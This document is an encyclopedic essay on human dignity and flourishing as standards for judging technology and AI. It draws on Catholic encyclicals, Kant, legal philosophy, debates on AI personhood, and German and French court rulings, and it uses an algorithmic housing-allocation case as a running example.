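# Human dignity and human flourishing as standards for judging technology and governing AI

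## What these frameworks are and where they come from

Many religious, philosophical and legal traditions hold that a technology is good only to the extent that it respects human dignity and helps people live well. Human dignity has several competing meanings. Here it means the worth each person has, which makes it wrong to treat anyone merely as a means. Human flourishing means living well as a human being across the whole of life, which is different from feeling pleased or getting what one wants. Popes, judges, lawmakers and philosophers have used the two ideas to judge factories, weapons, crops and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). The Catholic Church has the most developed version. Its head, Pope Leo XIV, published *Magnifica humanitas*, a formal teaching letter on AI, in May 2026.

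### One housing decision under four standards

Suppose a city has 300 vacant public flats and 6,000 households on its waiting list. Caseworkers take ten weeks to fill a flat. A company offers software that ranks all the applicants in an afternoon, using old tenancy records to predict who will pay the rent and stay. Should the city buy it?

An official who judges by efficiency compares staff hours, rent arrears and the weeks that flats stand empty, and the software probably does better on those measures. A colleague who judges by total welfare adds up the gains and losses of everyone concerned. She may well object to the software, because the families who would gain most from a flat often have the worst rent records, and she would want the company to rebuild the ranking around need. Someone who judges by consent asks whether the applicants agreed to be ranked. They ticked a box on a form,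 but a family sleeping in a car is too desperate for housing to refuse.

Suppose one applicant has moved five times in three years to get away from a violent partner. In the old records, tenants who moved often tended to leave early, so every move lowers her score. The prediction may be accurate. If it is, that settles the matter for the official who cares about efficiency, while the one who cares about total welfare will weigh her loss against other people's gains. Someone who judges by dignity and flourishing has two complaints. The first is that the city has treated her as a set of risk factors, without giving her reasons or a chance to answer, and this wrongs her even if total welfare increases. The second is that a forecast of rent payments doesn't measure what she needs a home for, which is to be safe, keep her children in one school and put down roots.

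This does not mean that dignity favours the caseworkers. They have prejudices and bad days, and ten more weeks in a shelter do nothing for a family's dignity. The software might meet all four standards if it gave readable reasons, let people correct the record and allowed an appeal to a person with real power to overrule it. A defender of total welfare can also reply that this view already counts humiliation as a harm, but it counts it as an amount, so a large enough benefit to others can outweigh it. People who hold the dignity view think that no benefit to others can justify certain ways of treating a person.

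A framework for evaluating technology needs a standard, a way to apply it and someone to apply it. Efficiency has all three. In housing, for example, the standard can be cost per flat, which a finance department applies using a set of accounts. This probably explains much of efficiency's success, since it can decide a case by default without anyone having argued that it should. Dignity and flourishing are standards with a long history, but there is much less agreement about how to apply them or who should judge.

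### The Catholic documents

Catholic social teaching is what the Catholic Church has taught about society, the economy and politics since 1891. Church documents also call it "Social Doctrine". The Church's thinking about technology developed in seven main steps.

- Pope Leo XIII, in *Rerum Novarum* (1891), counted the growth of industry and the discoveries of science among the elements of the conflict between owners and workers, and condemned employers who "misuse men as though they were things in the pursuit of gain".
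- In the Second Vatican Council's *Gaudium et spes* (1965), the assembled bishops held that technical advances can supply the material for human progress but cannot bring it about by themselves.
- Pope Paul VI (1967), in *Populorum Progressio*, called technology meaningless unless it benefits people, and measured the benefit by what Catholics now call integral human development: the development of every person and of the whole person, not of the economy alone.
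- Pope John Paul II (1979), in *Redemptor Hominis*, ranked ethics above technology and persons above things, and asked of all progress whether it makes human life "more human".
- Pope Francis (2015), in *Laudato si'*, attacked what he named the technocratic paradigm, the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit alone settle personal, social and economic decisions.
- Two Vatican departments took up AI directly in the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), where they argued that intelligence in a human being belongs to the whole person, while in a machine the word covers only the performance of tasks.
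- Leo XIV made AI the subject of a papal letter in *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), which officials present on the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* page as making human dignity the criterion for steering technical progress.

Leo XIV signed his letter on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after *Rerum novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Vatican published it on 25 May. Leo XIII wrote mainly about wages and property, Paul VI about poor nations and Francis about the environment. Technology was one subject among many before 2025, so papal teaching developed less directly towards this letter than the anniversary suggests.

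The popes also disagree, at least in emphasis, about where the fault lies when technology does harm. Pope Paul VI warned against technocracy, but he thought it a mistake to blame industrialization itself for the hardships that came with it. He blamed bad economic ideas that treated profit as the chief motive, competition as the supreme rule, and ownership as free of duties. Francis went further in a passage that *Ecology and Technology from "Laudato si'"* reprints, arguing that technological products are not neutral because they create a framework that shapes how people live in ways that suit powerful groups.

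Pope Francis's discussion of genetically modified cereals shows the difference in practice. He granted that the crops had brought economic growth in some regions and that nobody had conclusive proof that they harm human beings. But he observed that in many places, after the crops were introduced, a few owners had taken over the productive land, small producers had given up, and rural workers had become temporary labourers or moved to poor urban settlements. Testing only whether the grain was safe to eat would have missed these effects. He called not for a ban but for independent research and a debate in which farmers, consumers, scientists, seed producers and people living near sprayed fields could all speak and get reliable information.

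A sceptic can fairly answer that land law and credit, not seeds, concentrate farmland. Francis partly concedes this when he writes that the risks often come from improper or excessive use rather than from the technique. The same doubt applies to the housing software. The problem may be the ranking, or it may be that the city has 300 flats for 6,000 households and would have to turn most of them away by any method.

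### What authority these documents have, and over whom

Five of the seven documents are encyclicals, the formal teaching letters of popes. *Gaudium et spes* is a constitution that the bishops adopted in council, and *Antiqua et nova* is a note of lower rank. Encyclicals have high authority for Catholics, who owe their moral teaching serious assent even where the pope defines no dogma. The pope's judgments about changing facts, such as what a technology will do to employment, bind Catholics less strictly. Encyclicals have no legal force over states or companies. Pope Paul VI described Church and State as distinct powers, each supreme in its own sphere.

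The popes have also limited what they claim to know. The bishops of the Second Vatican Council wrote that the Church draws moral principles from its faith but does not always have solutions to particular problems, and that believers should respect the sciences' own laws and methods. So a Catholic housing official will find reasons and priorities in these documents, but no ruling on the software.

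The intended readership has widened. Pope Leo XIII addressed his letter to bishops, and told them that all human effort on the labour question would be in vain without the Church. By 1967 Paul VI was writing to Catholics and "to all men of good will". The Vatican departments wrote their note on AI especially for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but also hoped to reach anyone who thinks technology should serve the person and the common good (the social conditions that let people and groups reach their fulfilment). When Leo XIV presented *Magnifica humanitas*, he invited the whole human family, not just Church members, to work together to build a more fraternal society.

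Popes who write for everyone cannot rely on scripture alone, because a reader who does not believe in God has no reason to accept an argument from it. The popes usually answer that much of their case also rests on reason. Leo XIII appealed to "natural reason" alongside Christian philosophy when he condemned the misuse of workers, and John Paul II noted that the Council had defended religious freedom partly from a "purely human" position, on the basis of experience and reason. A nonbeliever can judge these arguments on their merits but cannot accept everything the popes teach, since Paul VI also taught that a humanism closed to God ends by turning against human beings.

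### The other sources

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant developed a strict idea of dignity that did not rest on revelation. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. He held that a thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but a person has dignity and so has no equivalent. Because of the word "merely", the principle allows a city to use people's information, as it must to house anyone, but forbids using people in ways that disregard their standing as reasoning agents with ends of their own.

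After the Second World War, governments wrote dignity into law. Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, begins by stating that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. John Paul II welcomed the Declaration as a basis for continually revising political programmes and systems, though he doubted whether states that accepted its letter were living by its spirit. Under later treaties and constitutions, courts can order a government to stop violating human dignity.

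The idea of flourishing is older. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle took the highest human good to be *eudaimonia*, an active life lived well and over its full length. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed a related modern view, the capability approach, which measures people's good by what they are really able to do and be. If two applicants receive identical third-floor flats in a building without a lift, and one of them uses a wheelchair, they have the same resource but very different capabilities.

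Secular humanists share much of this concern but not the theology. They hold that people can use reason, experience and care for one another to work out how to live. Humanist organisations set out this position in the Amsterdam Declaration of 1952.

These sources fit together less neatly than the phrase "dignity and flourishing" implies. Aristotle had a rich theory of the good life but also defended slavery, so a theory of flourishing does not by itself establish that people have equal worth. Kant insisted on equal worth but refused to base morality on happiness, so his principle offers little help in judging whether a lawful, respectful technology makes life shallower. Catholic teachers join the two ideas by claiming that every person has the same worth and also a nature to fulfil. The combination covers more cases than either idea alone, but it depends on more premises that a critic can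 dispute.

### Value, principle, rule and procedure

Much confusion about dignity comes from mixing up four kinds of statement. A value identifies something that matters, such as human dignity, but not what anyone should do about it. A principle gives general direction, such as "do not decide a person's fate without treating her as someone who can give and receive reasons". A rule is specific enough that people can tell whether someone has broken it, such as "the city must send every rejected applicant written reasons within 14 days". A procedure sets out who does what and in which order. For example, an officer reviews each low score, a panel hears appeals, and an auditor checks the software every year.

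The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished rules from principles in 1967. A valid rule settles any case it covers, whereas a principle has weight, and a judge may have to balance it against principles that favor the opposite outcome. In the housing office, the principle of giving reasons can conflict with the principle of housing people quickly, and the 14-day rule is one way to settle that conflict in advance.

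Pope Leo XIII moved down these levels in one paragraph. He started from the worker's dignity as a person and derived the principle that employers must not use people as things. He then listed narrower duties: to leave workers time for religion, not to work them beyond their strength, and not to give them work unsuited to their sex and age. The last of these shows that a specific duty can become outdated sooner than the value behind it. In 1965 the bishops of the Second Vatican Council, reasoning from the same equal dignity, condemned discrimination based on sex, and few people today would word Leo's list as he did.

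Failures also happen between levels. A city council can declare its respect for dignity and change nothing because nobody turned the value into a rule. It can pass a good rule but give no one the job of enforcing it. Pope Francis observed that well-framed laws often remain a dead letter, citing countries that have clear forest protection laws but keep silent while people repeatedly break them. Or the council can follow its procedure exactly while an officer signs off 200 scores an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each. Each failure needs its own repair, and the complaint that "dignity is too vague" may be a fair criticism of the value but not of the 14-day rule.

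The claim that technology is good only so far as it respects dignity and helps people live well raises two questions. The first is whether the claim is sound, which depends on whether its premises are true and whether they justify the word "only". The second is whether it can guide decisions, so that two honest officials who accept it and have the same facts about the housing software would have reason to decide alike. Answering one question does not settle the other. Cost per flat, for example, is an easy standard to apply, but hardly anyone believes it is all that matters in housing people. The claim about dignity could be true but of little use to the official with 6,000 files on her desk.

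## Human dignity: its meanings and its foundations

The housing official has to know what "dignity" means before she can judge software by it, and people use the word in at least four senses. Leo XIV distinguishes moral, social, existential and ontological dignity in paragraph 52 of *Magnifica humanitas*. The distinction comes from *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration that the Vatican's doctrinal office spent five years preparing, partly to clear up confusion about the term.

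### Four senses of one word

- Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom. Those who act against their conscience can lose it.
- Social dignity depends on the conditions in which people live. Someone who calls extreme poverty undignified is judging the poverty and not the poor.
- Existential dignity depends on how people experience their own lives. Serious illness, addiction or a violent home can take it away, and some people who lack nothing essential still struggle to live with peace, joy or hope.
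- Ontological dignity belongs to every human being simply by existing, so nobody can earn it or lose it.

The applicant who moved five times to escape a violent partner has lost social dignity if she is now sleeping in a shelter, and perhaps existential dignity on bad nights, but her moral dignity is intact. Her former partner may still have a warm flat, but he lost his moral dignity by beating her. Both keep their full ontological dignity, so the city may not abandon her, and the police may arrest him but not torture him.

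The distinction answers the complaint, made by the psychologist Steven Pinker among others, that people contradict themselves when they say both that slavery takes away dignity and that nothing can. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave a similar answer from law in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2009). In a slave society, a man who is legally free may be put in chains by mistake, and his legal freedom entitles him to demand their removal. Similarly, people can have a dignity that others are failing to respect.

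Distinguishing the senses of dignity does not settle the disputes in which people use them. A dying patient who wants to end what she calls an undignified life is usually talking about existential dignity, while the Vatican condemns euthanasia as an offence against ontological dignity. She can agree that no illness reduces her worth and still ask why having that worth means she must go on living.

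### What gives people dignity

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the word had no stable use for the unearned worth of all persons until about 1830 to 1850. Before then it mostly meant rank. Most philosophers today roughly agree that human dignity is supposed to be a worth or standing that people do not have to earn, that cannot be traded off against ordinary goods, and that calls for respect. They disagree about which feature of human beings gives them dignity.

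Catholics base human dignity on the belief that God created human beings in his own image, as Leo XIV explains in paragraphs 50 to 53 of his letter. In its 2024 declaration, the Vatican also teaches that God confirmed the worth of body and soul by taking on a human life in Jesus, and that he calls everyone to share his own life for ever. The image does not consist in intelligence, so clever people do not have more of it. Some early Christian writers, including Irenaeus, distinguished this image, which people always keep, from a likeness to God, which they can develop or damage by their choices. This distinction roughly explains how the Church can hold that a murderer has disfigured himself but lost none of his ontological dignity.

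This account explains equality very well, since God's love for people does not depend on their talents. But it won't persuade a reader who doubts that God exists. The Vatican maintains that people can recognise human dignity by reason alone, though faith helps them greatly to do so. The history is also more complicated than believers sometimes suppose. The historian of philosophy Bonnie Kent, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, found that medieval Christian scholars wrote a great deal about dignity and the image of God but did not combine them into anything like the modern idea of equal basic worth.

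Kant grounds human dignity in reason. His rule against using people merely as a means is known as the formula of humanity. "Humanity" here refers to the capacities to set oneself goals, weigh reasons and act on them, rather than to the species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* illustrates the rule by comparing a horse with a taxi driver. A traveller may use either to get across town, but the driver has chosen his line of work, so the traveller must treat him in a way that he could agree to on reflection, for instance by paying the agreed fare.

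The test is whether people could consent, which is different from whether they said yes. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004), the formula requires at the very least that every agent an action affects could rationally consent to it. The family sleeping in a car ticked the box on the housing form. But if the company keeps its scoring method secret, no applicant is in a position to accept or refuse it, even one who ticked the box.

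An "end" in Kant's formula works more like self-preservation than like a goal to bring about. People seldom pursue self-preservation as a project, but it stops them from doing dangerous things. Humanity likewise limits what people may do in pursuit of everything else, and it also gives them a reason to develop their own abilities and to help others with the goals they have chosen. The respect it demands does not depend on esteem. A housing officer may admire one tenant and despair of another, but she owes both the same basic regard, and Kant thought that even the most vicious people keep their claim to it. He contrasts dignity with price because a person cannot be replaced as a thing can. A city can replace a boiler, but housing a new tenant does not make up for letting the last one die of cold.

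Scholars dispute where dignity belongs in Kant's theory. Dietmar von der Pfordten (2009), in *On the Dignity of Man in Kant*, pointed out that Kant attached dignity to his later idea of a kingdom of ends rather than to the formula of humanity. The kingdom of ends is a community of rational beings who make the moral laws that bind them all. On that reading, people have dignity in their demanding role as makers of moral law.

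Waldron drew on an older meaning of dignity, a rank with its own rights and powers, such as that of a king, bishop or professor. In his view, human dignity is still a high rank, but everybody now holds it. He compared it with the status of a judge. The law protects that status by punishing contempt of court, and Poland's constitution does so by requiring the state to pay judges in keeping with the dignity of their office, but the status includes more than these protections. Similarly, a ban on degrading treatment protects only part of what it means to hold the rank of a human being.

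Waldron explains how dignity works in law better than he explains why everyone should have it. He notes that lawmakers can have good reasons to recognise a status even when no moral fact underlies it. His example is ancient Athens, whose citizens treated one another as equals because this made a certain kind of politics possible. But the Athenians gave that equality only to free-born men, so the example also shows that a status recognised for such reasons need not extend to everyone.

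The political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni thinks that equality can be justified without dignity. In *Humanity without Dignity* (2017), he argued that none of the usual foundations shows why people have equal worth, and asked instead when and why it is wrong to treat someone as an inferior. He answered that it is wrong when it is socially cruel, meaning that it exploits a person's vulnerability to attack her ability to keep a sense of who she is. This account fits stigma, humiliation and torture well, but it is less clear how it protects a human being who has never had a sense of self.

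### Protecting choice and limiting it

People who agree about where dignity comes from can still disagree about what it is for. The legal theorists Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword contrasted dignity as empowerment with dignity as constraint in *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw* (2001). Dignity as empowerment gives others a reason to respect a person's choices and to ensure that she can choose. Dignity as constraint limits what she may choose, even when she harms nobody else.

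If a man wants to sell a kidney to pay his debts, an official who thinks of dignity as empowerment will ask whether the man understands the risk and whether anyone is pressuring him. An official who thinks of dignity as constraint will say that a person's body is not for sale, even if that person wants to sell it. European governments took the second view in 1997, when they included a ban on financial gain from the human body in the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine. Courts have also sometimes invoked dignity against the wishes of the person whose dignity was at stake.

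Beyleveld and Brownsword favour empowerment, and they are right that "constraint" can mean a majority imposing its idea of decency. But few traditions treat dignity only as empowerment or only as constraint. Kant defended self-government, yet he condemned selling a tooth for transplant into someone else's mouth, because his formula also protects the humanity in oneself. The Second Vatican Council defended people's freedom to act on their own judgment without coercion, but in 2024 the Vatican rejected the idea that dignity turns every preference into a right.

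Technology companies already raise this problem. A firm might offer a widower a chatbot that imitates his late wife. If he knows what it is and wants it, someone who sees dignity as empowerment would probably not object. The Vatican warned in *Antiqua et nova* against replacing relationships with a "lifeless image", a position closer to dignity as constraint. It also condemned passing off an AI system as a person. Both sides can agree on that, because someone who has been deceived has not really chosen.

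### The argument for equal and inalienable dignity

Catholics and many secular writers hold that dignity is equal in everyone and that nobody can lose it. Their reasoning usually runs like this:

1. Some ways of treating human beings are wrong whatever benefits they bring, because of the worth of the human being concerned.
2. This worth protects every human being equally, including newborns, unconscious patients and murderers.
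3. If other people conferred it, or if people earned it by talent or good conduct, it would vary from one person to the next and could disappear.
4. So it must rest on something that every human being has equally and cannot lose while he or she exists.
5. Only human nature itself fits that description.
6. Therefore all human beings have equal and inalienable dignity.

A defender of total welfare will reject the argument's starting point, since she thinks a large enough benefit can justify anything. For those who accept it, the argument depends mostly on the claim that the same worth protects everyone equally, which is already close to the conclusion. The Vatican supports this claim by warning that without a foundation in what people are, respect for dignity would depend on "varying and arbitrary judgments". That is a good reason to hope such a foundation exists, but not evidence that it does.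 The better defence is that most people are surer that it would be wrong to use an unconscious patient for spare parts than they are of any moral theory, so it is reasonable to ask what would have to be true for them to be right.

Waldron's account casts doubt on another step, the claim that worth conferred by people must vary, because a legislature can confer a status on everybody equally. It could later withdraw that status, but governments have violated "inherent" dignity too, so calling dignity inherent does not by itself make anyone safer. Calling it inherent does let us say that an owner violates a slave's dignity even in a society that never granted slaves any, which we could not say if dignity existed only where a society granted it.

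### The people whom an appeal to capacity leaves out

Explaining equal worth by appeal to human nature faces a harder objection. Philosophers usually say human nature is special because of some capacity, such as reasoning, choosing or loving. But people have any such capacity in different degrees, and some human beings lack it entirely. An anencephalic infant, who lacks most of the brain from birth, will never reason or choose.

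Differences in degree are the easier problem. The American philosopher John Rawls observed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that some points in a circle lie nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Likewise, if dignity requires only a minimum capacity for moral thought, everyone with that minimum has equal dignity. Kant similarly held that a person's basic status does not depend on how far she has developed her moral capacities, so young children and people in a temporary coma have it too.

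Kant's account of dignity seems to exclude a few human beings, those who lack the moral capacities it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses from his followers. Allen Wood accepts the exclusion but argues that people still have duties regarding such human beings, for example out of kindness to their families. Christine Korsgaard's work suggests that, because mistakes about who has moral capacities are both likely and terrible, everyone should presume that a human being has them unless the contrary evidence is very strong. Patrick Kain argues that Kant's own biology and psychology imply that every human being has the necessary nature. Oliver Sensen bases the duty of respect on the agent who owes it, not on any feature of the person who receives it.

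Wood's answer is candid but hard to accept, because it implies that cruelty to a child without a working brain wrongs someone other than the child. Caution helps only where there is real doubt, and there is very little doubt in cases of anencephaly.

The Catholic reply rests on an old definition of a person as an individual "of a rational nature". On this view, an individual can have a rational nature without being able to exercise it. A dog with three legs still belongs to a four-legged kind, so its missing leg counts as an injury, whereas a fish's lack of legs does not. The Vatican holds, on the same reasoning, that the unborn, the unconscious and older people in distress remain persons even though they cannot do what persons typically do.

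Critics find it odd to judge an individual by what is normal for others. If one chimpanzee could talk and reason as well as any adult human, most people would judge it by its own abilities, not those of its species. Critics ask why the infant should then be judged by the abilities of hers. A defender can answer that either one's own capacities or the nature of one's kind is enough for dignity. That is consistent, but someone who shares neither the Church's theology nor its view of natures will still want to know why the kind should matter.

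### The charge of speciesism

In 1672 the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf remarked that a person's last argument against a man who insults him is usually "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The remark shows how naturally people claim dignity by setting themselves above animals.

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer thinks it is a prejudice to give less weight to a being's interests merely because it belongs to another species. His book *Animal Liberation* (1975) popularised the word "speciesism" for this. He argues that the ability to suffer is what matters, and that equal suffering deserves equal weight whoever feels it. He asks what could justify experimenting on an ape but never on an infant with irreversible brain damage and no greater awareness. If people can only reply that the infant is human, he thinks they are treating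 species the way a racist treats skin colour.

The Vatican's declaration makes membership of the human species the only requirement for dignity, so it seems open to the charge that favouring our own species is like racism. Its defenders would say that species membership matters because of the nature that comes with it, and they can add that the declaration also recognises that other creatures have value beyond their usefulness to people. The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argued instead that to be human is to stand in human relationships, such as being somebody's child, and that these generate claims no test of intelligence could capture. Bernard Williams, in his essay "The Human Prejudice", rejected the comparison with racism, partly because human beings can only decide what matters from a human standpoint.

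Singer accepts that killing a chimpanzee can be worse than killing a human being who will never be self-aware, and many disabled people regard that as proof that his reasoning has gone wrong. But he is surely right that animals matter more than most people's habits imply, and a defender of human dignity can concede this. Korsgaard later argued that human beings must regard animals, too, as ends in themselves, and Switzerland's constitution has had a clause on the dignity of living beings since 1992. Secular defenders have the most difficulty with the other half of the charge, that being human adds nothing, because they have kept the Church's conclusion about every human being without the theology that explained it.

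### Whether AI systems could have dignity

Leo XIV denies in paragraph 99 of *Magnifica humanitas* that AI systems have experience, conscience or understanding. The Vatican had already given reasons in *Antiqua et nova*, which argues that human intelligence grows through the body, the senses, emotions and relationships. A person can therefore learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, while a machine learns from recorded data. The document also holds that only human beings make free decisions, accept the consequences and hear the voice of conscience. AI performs tasks without thinking and can produce sympathetic words without empathy, so it is "a tool, not a person".

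Little of this depends on AI doing its tasks badly. The Vatican granted that AI often rivals or surpasses people in speed and skill. In January 2025 it also wrote that AI could not "currently" replicate moral discernment, but claims like that go out of date quickly. Better systems can refute it if moral discernment means giving advice that thoughtful people would endorse, but good advice would not show that a system has a conscience of its own to answer to, if that is what the term means.

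Writing in Commonweal in 2025, the political scientist Thomas Banchoff defended the Vatican's distinction and called the belief that computers might become conscious an article of faith without solid evidence. But he conceded that the gap between human and machine intelligence may close if scientists one day trace consciousness and free will to material causes and reproduce them in machines.

The Vatican's case also contains a tension. *Antiqua et nova* states that a person's worth does not depend on skills or cognitive achievements. If dignity does not come from abilities, the Vatican cannot deny it to machines by listing the abilities they lack. The Church again responds that people have a rational nature even when they cannot use it, while a machine only imitates what such a nature produces. A sceptic will ask how anyone could tell the difference from the outside.

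Strong evidence that an AI system could suffer would matter far more to some philosophers than to others. For Singer, the capacity to suffer would be enough to give the system interests that count, whatever it was made of. A Kantian would ask whether it could govern itself by moral reasons. If it could, it would have dignity even without feelings, because Kant wrote about rational beings in general and not only about humans. Legislators who shared Waldron's view of dignity as a rank would have to decide whether to extend that rank to the system. On the Catholic account, suffering alone would make the machine more like an animal, and even a machine that reasoned would not belong to the human species.

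Human beings would not lose their dignity in any of these cases, since it never depended on being better than something else. The political theorist George Kateb's account is a partial exception, because he holds that the human species as a whole has a stature beyond comparison with other species. That claim might not hold if humans had equals.

### Personhood as a status that people confer

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose setting aside the question of what AI systems really are. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers to solve practical problems, and they argue that a society can confer the parts separately. Legal systems have already treated ships and a river in this way without requiring proof that they were conscious or could reason. Maritime courts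 can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, because its owners are often far away or out of reach. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, after more than a century of struggle, in a way that respected the local Māori people's view of it as an ancestor.

They imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner. If it then does harm, there is nobody to sue. A court could treat the system like the ship and seize its funds or shut it down. This seems sensible, and a Catholic or a Kantian could accept it, because legal personality of this kind, which companies have had for centuries, implies nothing about dignity.

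The conflict begins when Leibo and colleagues apply the same account to human beings. They hold that a community confers every form of personhood, moral as well as legal. They also draw on Roman law, under which an owner could cap his own liability by giving a slave a fund to trade with, the *peculium*, and they suggest something similar for AI agents. The *peculium* worked as a way of handling commercial risk, but it gave the slave responsibilities without freedom, so an arrangement can solve a governance problem for others and still fail the person subject to it.

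They can reply that people can always use one set of norms to criticise another, as abolitionists did. But believers in inherent dignity make the stronger claim that slavery wronged the slave even in a town where every free citizen approved of it and no one had yet thought of an objection.

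## Dignity as a limit: court rulings and autonomous weapons

Judges have had to decide cases about dignity even though philosophers disagree about its foundation. German judges have done so especially often because Article 1 of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, declares human dignity inviolable and requires every public authority to respect and protect it.

### The object formula

In the 1950s the German jurist Günter Dürig, drawing on Kant, wrote that the state violates dignity when it reduces a particular human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. Lawyers call this test the object formula, and Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, adopted it. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the court wrote that the state may not turn anyone into its "mere object" by treating them in a way that calls into question their standing as a conscious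 subject with rights.

The word "mere" matters here, as "merely" does in Kant. A state uses people when it taxes them or calls them as witnesses, and it locks up burglars against their will, but all of them can challenge their treatment in court. In a 1970 case about secret telephone tapping, the judges admitted that the formula gives only general guidance, since anyone who must obey a law she dislikes is in some sense its object, so they apply it case by case.

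The Basic Law lets parliament limit the right to life by statute, which is why a police marksman may lawfully shoot a hostage-taker, but it doesn't allow any limit on dignity. Once judges find that a measure violates dignity, its benefits can't justify it, so the argument is over whether the measure treats someone as an object.

### The hijacked aircraft

On 5 January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small plane, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre while two fighter jets followed him. After about half an hour the authorities realised he was confused and acting alone. They met his demands, and he landed and did not resist arrest.

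With this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, the German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act, which became law in January 2005. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone evidently meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could prevent this. The air force first had to try to warn and reroute the plane. Six people complained to the Constitutional Court that the Act let the state kill the victims of a crime. The judges accepted that they had enough at stake to sue because they flew often.

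The moral case for the Act depends on counting lives. In *Terror* (2015), a play by the lawyer Ferdinand von Schirach, a hijacker steers an airliner with 164 people on board towards a stadium that holds 70,000. If the fighter pilot does nothing, the passengers die along with thousands of spectators. If he fires, only the passengers die, a few minutes earlier than they otherwise would have.

The judges declared section 14(3) void. They reasoned that the passengers and crew are already helpless in the hijacker's hands, and that a state that shoots them down also treats them as objects, because it kills them to save others. They rejected the argument that these people are doomed anyway, because the constitution protects every life equally, however little of it remains. They called the suggestion that passengers consent to this when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". They also rejected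 the argument that the passengers had become part of the weapon, because they thought that describing people as part of a thing again treats them as objects. They left open whether citizens might ever have to give their lives to save the state itself, since hijackings of this kind do not threaten its existence.

The judges agreed that the people in the stadium also have a right to the state's protection. But they held that the state may protect people only by means the constitution permits, which do not include deliberately killing innocent people. The legal scholar Oliver Lepsius asked whether the state may weigh the lives in the plane against those on the ground, and summed up the court's answer as "Definitely not".

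Part of this reasoning is weak. The judges wrote that the state would kill the passengers "as a means to save others", but the air force has no use for their deaths and would fire just as readily at an empty plane. Many philosophers think it can be permissible to kill people as a side effect where it would be wrong to kill them as a means, and on that view the pilot resembles one who bombs a munitions factory and kills people living nearby. The judges had a stronger argument that passengers with only minutes to live keep their full protection, because otherwise hospitals would owe less to the dying. But a defender of the Act can accept that each passenger's life counts in full and still point out that 164 deaths are fewer than 70,000. The ruling ultimately depends on the conviction that a state is more responsible for the innocent people it kills than for those it fails to save.

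The judges also worried that the minister might kill everyone on a plane that was never going to crash. A pilots' association told them that interceptors can get only a limited view of a suspicious plane, and that a hijacker's aims usually remain guesswork to the end. An organisation of cabin crew added that the situation on board can change within seconds. Better cameras and radio links would reduce this worry but would not affect the objection to treating passengers as objects.

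The judges saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only attackers on board, because attackers can turn back at any time, and holding them to the consequences of their choices treats them as responsible subjects. Section 14(3) was void even for these planes, because the judges then thought the constitution barred military weapons in disaster relief. The court relaxed that view in 2012. The ruling covers deployments outside a state of war, and it leaves open whether a minister or pilot who ignored it would be guilty of a crime. Audiences of *Terror* vote on the verdict, and most have acquitted the pilot. They are not necessarily contradicting the court, since someone can believe that no law should authorise an act and still not want to punish the person who did it.

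### Bans that the protected person did not want

Passengers on a hijacked plane have not agreed to die, but officials have also invoked dignity to stop adults from doing things they had agreed to do. Beyleveld and Brownsword would call this dignity as constraint.

The dispute in the UN Human Rights Committee case *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002) began in July 1991, when Wackenheim, a 24-year-old Frenchman with dwarfism, started a job in which discotheque customers threw him short distances onto an air bed while he wore protective gear. In October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, near Paris, banned one of the shows, and the mayor of Aix-en-Provence banned another. Wackenheim sued over both bans and won. The judges in Versailles found no evidence that the show would disturb the peace, and those in Marseille found that it did not offend human dignity.

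France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, overturned both rulings in 1995. It objected that the customers were using a disabled man as a projectile, reasoning that resembled the object formula. It held that respect for dignity is part of public order, so a mayor may ban such a show even where no local circumstances make it a risk.

The company stopped organising the shows, and Wackenheim lost his work. He complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that oversees the main treaty on civil and political rights. He argued that there were no jobs for dwarves in France and that dignity consists in having a job. The French government replied that the bans protected his own right to respect. His lawyer asked whether mayors would become censors of public morality and courts would rule on citizens' happiness.

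The committee found no violation, but it ruled only on his claim of discrimination. It refused to consider his privacy complaint because he had not first taken it to the French courts. The members thought France had an objective reason to single out people with dwarfism, since they were the only people whom customers could throw. They also accepted that the ban was necessary for public order, which "brings into play considerations of human dignity", and acknowledged that France might have similar grounds for banning other activities that it allowed. The committee did not have to decide the hardest question, whether a government may override a man's own considered view of his dignity in order to protect it.

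An article in *Inter Gentes*, *"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency*, treats the case as a prime example of the conflict between human rights based on dignity and human rights based on agency. In the Vatican's terms, the dispute was about Wackenheim's social dignity, not his ontological dignity, which was never in danger. Both sides had a point, because the shows made him a spectacle and the bans left him unemployed. The best argument for the bans is that if customers get used to throwing a man with dwarfism, other people with the condition may face more mockery, which they never agreed to. This is a claim about effects, though, and the Council of State did not base its ruling on evidence of them.

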